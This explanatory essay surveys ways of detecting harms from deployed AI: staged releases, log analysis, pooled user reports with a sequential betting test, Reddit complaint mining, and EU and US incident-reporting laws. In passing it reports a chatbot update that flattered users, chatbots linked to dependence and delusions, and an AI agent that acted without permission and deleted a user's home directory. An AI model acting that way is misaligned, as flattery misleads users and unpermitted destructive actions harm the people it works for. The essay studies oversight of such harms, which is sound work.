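Automated classifiers make mistakes, but the comparison can still work. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 0.1% of users in both groups, the developer would need about 172,000 people in each group. Detecting slow or subtle effects, like the small rise in depression discussed earlier, takes far larger groups and much more time.

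The choice of outcomes to measure matters as much as the number of users, since users' ratings had favoured OpenAI's flattering update. Instead of relying on ratings, a developer could start from the losses in a hazard analysis and identify which would produce detectable signs before the stage ends. For emotional dependence, the signs might be messages in which users mention avoiding friends. Some outcomes, such as time spent with other people, don't appear in a company's logs, so the developer would have to survey some users in both groups.

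Frequent checking also causes false alarms. A developer who tests for a difference ten times at the usual 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the update changes nothing. Statisticians have designed sequential tests, which allow repeated checks without this problem. Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) cites a method for ending an experiment early when it harms one group, even one the experimenters did not name beforehand.

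Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a harm reaches before anyone notices it. If OpenAI had given the flattering update to only 1% of users for the first week, it might have learned the same thing with far fewer people exposed. It would not have found the problem sooner, and might have found it later, because a smaller group produces fewer complaints.

Staged release partly answers the objection that monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. But the first users still bear a risk for everyone else, usually without knowing it. A short first stage will also miss effects that take months to appear. To detect these, a developer could keep a small random group on the old version for longer, though this would not reveal harms that spread to people in both groups, such as falling trust in the news.

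### Analysis of real conversations

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer has a record of what people type and what the system replies. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Clio automatically groups similar conversations and has Claude write a label for each group. It is meant partly to find uses that nobody thought to look for, which a test set cannot do because someone has to write the tests first.

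Logs can reveal problems that users would never report, such as growing dependence, because they show how long conversations last and what they are about. In principle, a developer could notice a new pattern within days.

Reading private conversations is intrusive, even for a good purpose. Grouping them is less intrusive if staff see only a label, such as "advice about divorce", and the number of conversations it covers. But if a developer withholds small groups because the people in them might be identifiable, staff will not see the rarest problems, which are the ones that tests before release are most likely to have missed.

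Searching for a known but rare danger creates the opposite problem, because most flags may be false alarms. False alarms matter little when a developer is comparing two versions of a system, but they matter a lot if each flag leads to a call to someone's family or the police.

Logs also cover only the conversation, so they do not show whether a user later followed the advice, lost a friend or moved to another service. People who never used the system, such as someone whose photograph a stranger altered, may not appear as complainants. Developers usually have no logs for models that anyone can download. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish, which depends on the commercial pressures described earlier.

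### Pooling reports from individuals

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a specific AI system report problems with it. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action agreed in advance. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about an AI note-taking tool, find that it tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, and warn staff.

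The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as the hospital, or an outside body. A developer can fix a fault immediately but may prefer to ignore it. An outside body cannot change the system, though it can go to the press or a court.

Two American databases illustrate why it is essential to combine the reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Academics have found troubling trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. By contrast, officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several this way. A project called FairFare pooled data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, which helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation.

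The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues explains how to test whether one group suffers more than others. The administrator compares the group's share of reports with its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and the administrator wants an alarm when its share of reports exceeds 1.5 times that, the threshold is 15% of reports.

One version of the test works like a series of bets against the claim that the share is 15% or less. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In a simplified form, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group files exactly 15% of reports, the bet is fair, because on average the stake stays the same:

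$$0.15 \times 1.85 + 0.85 \times 0.85 = 1$$

Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 200. If the administrator tests 20 groups and raises an alarm whenever any group's stake reaches 200, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 in 10, however often anyone checks. If the group really files 30% of the reports, its stake will typically pass 200 after about 75 reports. For example, if 23 of 75 reports came from the group, the stake would be about 298.

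The calculation assumes that reports arrive independently, so an organised campaign could trigger a false alarm. Even a correct alarm shows only that the group files more than its share of reports. What it implies about harm depends on how readily people report:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{share of reports} \,/\, \text{share of users}}{\text{relative reporting rate}}$$

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The relative reporting rate is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average. The table applies this to 100,000 applicants, of whom 10,000 belong to the group. Outside the group, 1,800 people suffer harm and 180 of them report it.

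| Situation | People harmed in the group | Reports from the group | Group's share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the harm, equal reporting | 400 | 40 | 18% |
| Twice the harm, half as likely to report | 400 | 20 | 10% |
| Same rate of harm, twice as likely to report | 200 | 40 | 18% |

In the second situation, under-reporting hides the problem, and no number of further reports would reveal it. This is a serious weakness for social harms, because people with the most to lose may be the least willing to complain, as in Rotterdam. In the third, over-reporting leads to a false alarm. An administrator can allow for some over-reporting by raising the threshold. For instance, if no group reports more than 25% more readily than average, a group with over 1.5 times its expected share of reports must have a relative risk of at least 1.2.

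Dai and colleagues checked how quickly the test could work by running it on old reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a threshold of twice a group's expected share, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Researchers had noticed the side effect through individual cases, but only later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. Dai and colleagues had the advantage of hindsight because they knew which side effect to examine.

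A second experiment used real mortgage decisions and simulated complaints. When every rejected applicant complained, the test needed an average of 519 reports to raise an alarm at a threshold of 1.2 and 9,977 at a threshold of 1.8, so an administrator who cautiously chose the higher threshold could wait a long time. At both thresholds, the groups that the test flagged first had in fact been refused loans despite healthy finances more often than average.

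So far this is good evidence that the statistics work, but not that people would send in reports or that anyone would act on them. The test also requires knowing what share of users each group makes up, which a bank may know but a chatbot company often does not. It detects only unequal harm, so it would miss a chatbot that made everyone equally lonely.

### Mining public complaints

People already complain about AI on social media, without any special reporting system. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out about 575,000 posts on harms from AI and summarised each one. It then drew short descriptions of problems from the summaries, merged similar ones, and sorted the most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

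User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output with 16% and psychological distress with 14%. A post could belong to more than one category. Some subcategories were more specific than those in an existing expert list of AI risks. One of these, with about 8,500 posts, was grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Other posts described AI agents acting without permission, including one that deleted a user's home directory.

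The researchers checked the filter on 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70% were about harm from AI, and one of the rejected posts had apparently been rejected by mistake. They report that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts, but that figure applies only to the sample, where half the posts were accepted. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumbered accepted ones by about nine to one. If the filter wrongly rejected posts at the same rate there, it missed up to 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80% of them. One mistake is too few for a reliable estimate, but the true figure could be well below 97%.

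Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method shortens the detection of harms "from months to days". The posts about lost companions did appear within days of each product change. But the researchers built their categories from all 18 months of posts and already knew the dates of the changes. They did not run the method live or compare its speed with that of journalists or incident databases. In August 2025, OpenAI noticed the backlash without this method and briefly brought GPT-4o back. A fairer test would be to run the method on new posts and record what it flagged before anyone else did.

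The reported growth in complaints should also be read with caution. The researchers chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest proportion of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. Communities chosen for their high proportion of complaints at the end will tend to show an increase, even if complaints across Reddit stayed level. Comparisons between categories are less affected, though a community that had recently turned to one topic could still distort them.

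Complaint mining is cheap, and it can include people who have never used the product. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer. Harms such as the concentration of power were too rare in the posts to form a category. The filter also excluded posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool, so it would have missed a Dutch parent complaining about a tax debt in 2014, since few parents could have known that a risk model was involved.

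Studying public posts also raises privacy concerns, because the people who wrote them have not agreed to take part in research. Rowe and colleagues paraphrased the posts they cited and plan to publish only summaries, which makes the writers harder to trace.

Visible complaints also don't always lead to action. Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two cases from about the same time. Funny and alarming examples of the flattering update spread widely on Twitter, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Reddit posts describing severe delusions after long use of ChatGPT led to no comparably decisive response. The delusions were also harder to fix, but the comparison still suggests that relying on public outcry favours harms that are easy to show in a screenshot.

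### Legal duties to monitor and report

Companies can abandon voluntary monitoring whenever it becomes awkward or expensive. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually their developers, to collect and analyse information about how the systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Slight harm to many people, such as a small rise in loneliness, would usually fall outside the definition.

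Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Articles 72 and 73, which contain these duties, are not among the listed exceptions. But for uses such as hiring and welfare, the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk until December 2027, so the two articles appear to have little practical effect on those uses before then. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the European Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had still not published a final version after the amendments of July 2026. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027.

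The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, have applied since August 2025. That November, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents with models that pose systemic risk. The Act also allows individuals to complain to the authorities, and someone could combine these complaints into pooled reports.

Another part of the Act now addresses a harm that people discovered through use. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission identified the possible gap in the law in May. The ban took effect about eleven months after the Grok images appeared, which is quick for legislation but was too late to protect the women in those images.

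American state laws on the most advanced models concentrate on catastrophes. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, generally within 15 days. It defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Another California law, Senate Bill 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This is one of the few duties aimed at a social harm, but a count of referrals does not show how many people the chatbot failed to refer, or what happened to those it did refer.

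From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act is due to require developers of frontier models to test them, undergo regular audits and report incidents. It also creates an office to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang point out that the law identifies these models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it can miss a cheaply trained model that becomes dangerous when someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. They recommend basing the rules on a system's autonomy, tools and setting, and requiring the organisations that deploy it to report incidents too.

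The United States has no national system for collecting AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal for one by the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and compares it with the government's tracking of aviation incidents and medical-device failures. Such a database would help only if its users could learn from the entries, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages. It adds that the definition of an incident determines which events people recognise as incidents, so a database that accepts only sudden events with identifiable victims would miss the same gradual harms as the news-based collections.

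A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for harms, because they only have to report what they find. New York City's hiring law may have similarly discouraged companies from publishing audits. The EU's approach is stronger here, at least on paper, because Article 72 makes neglecting monitoring an offence even if no incident has come to light.
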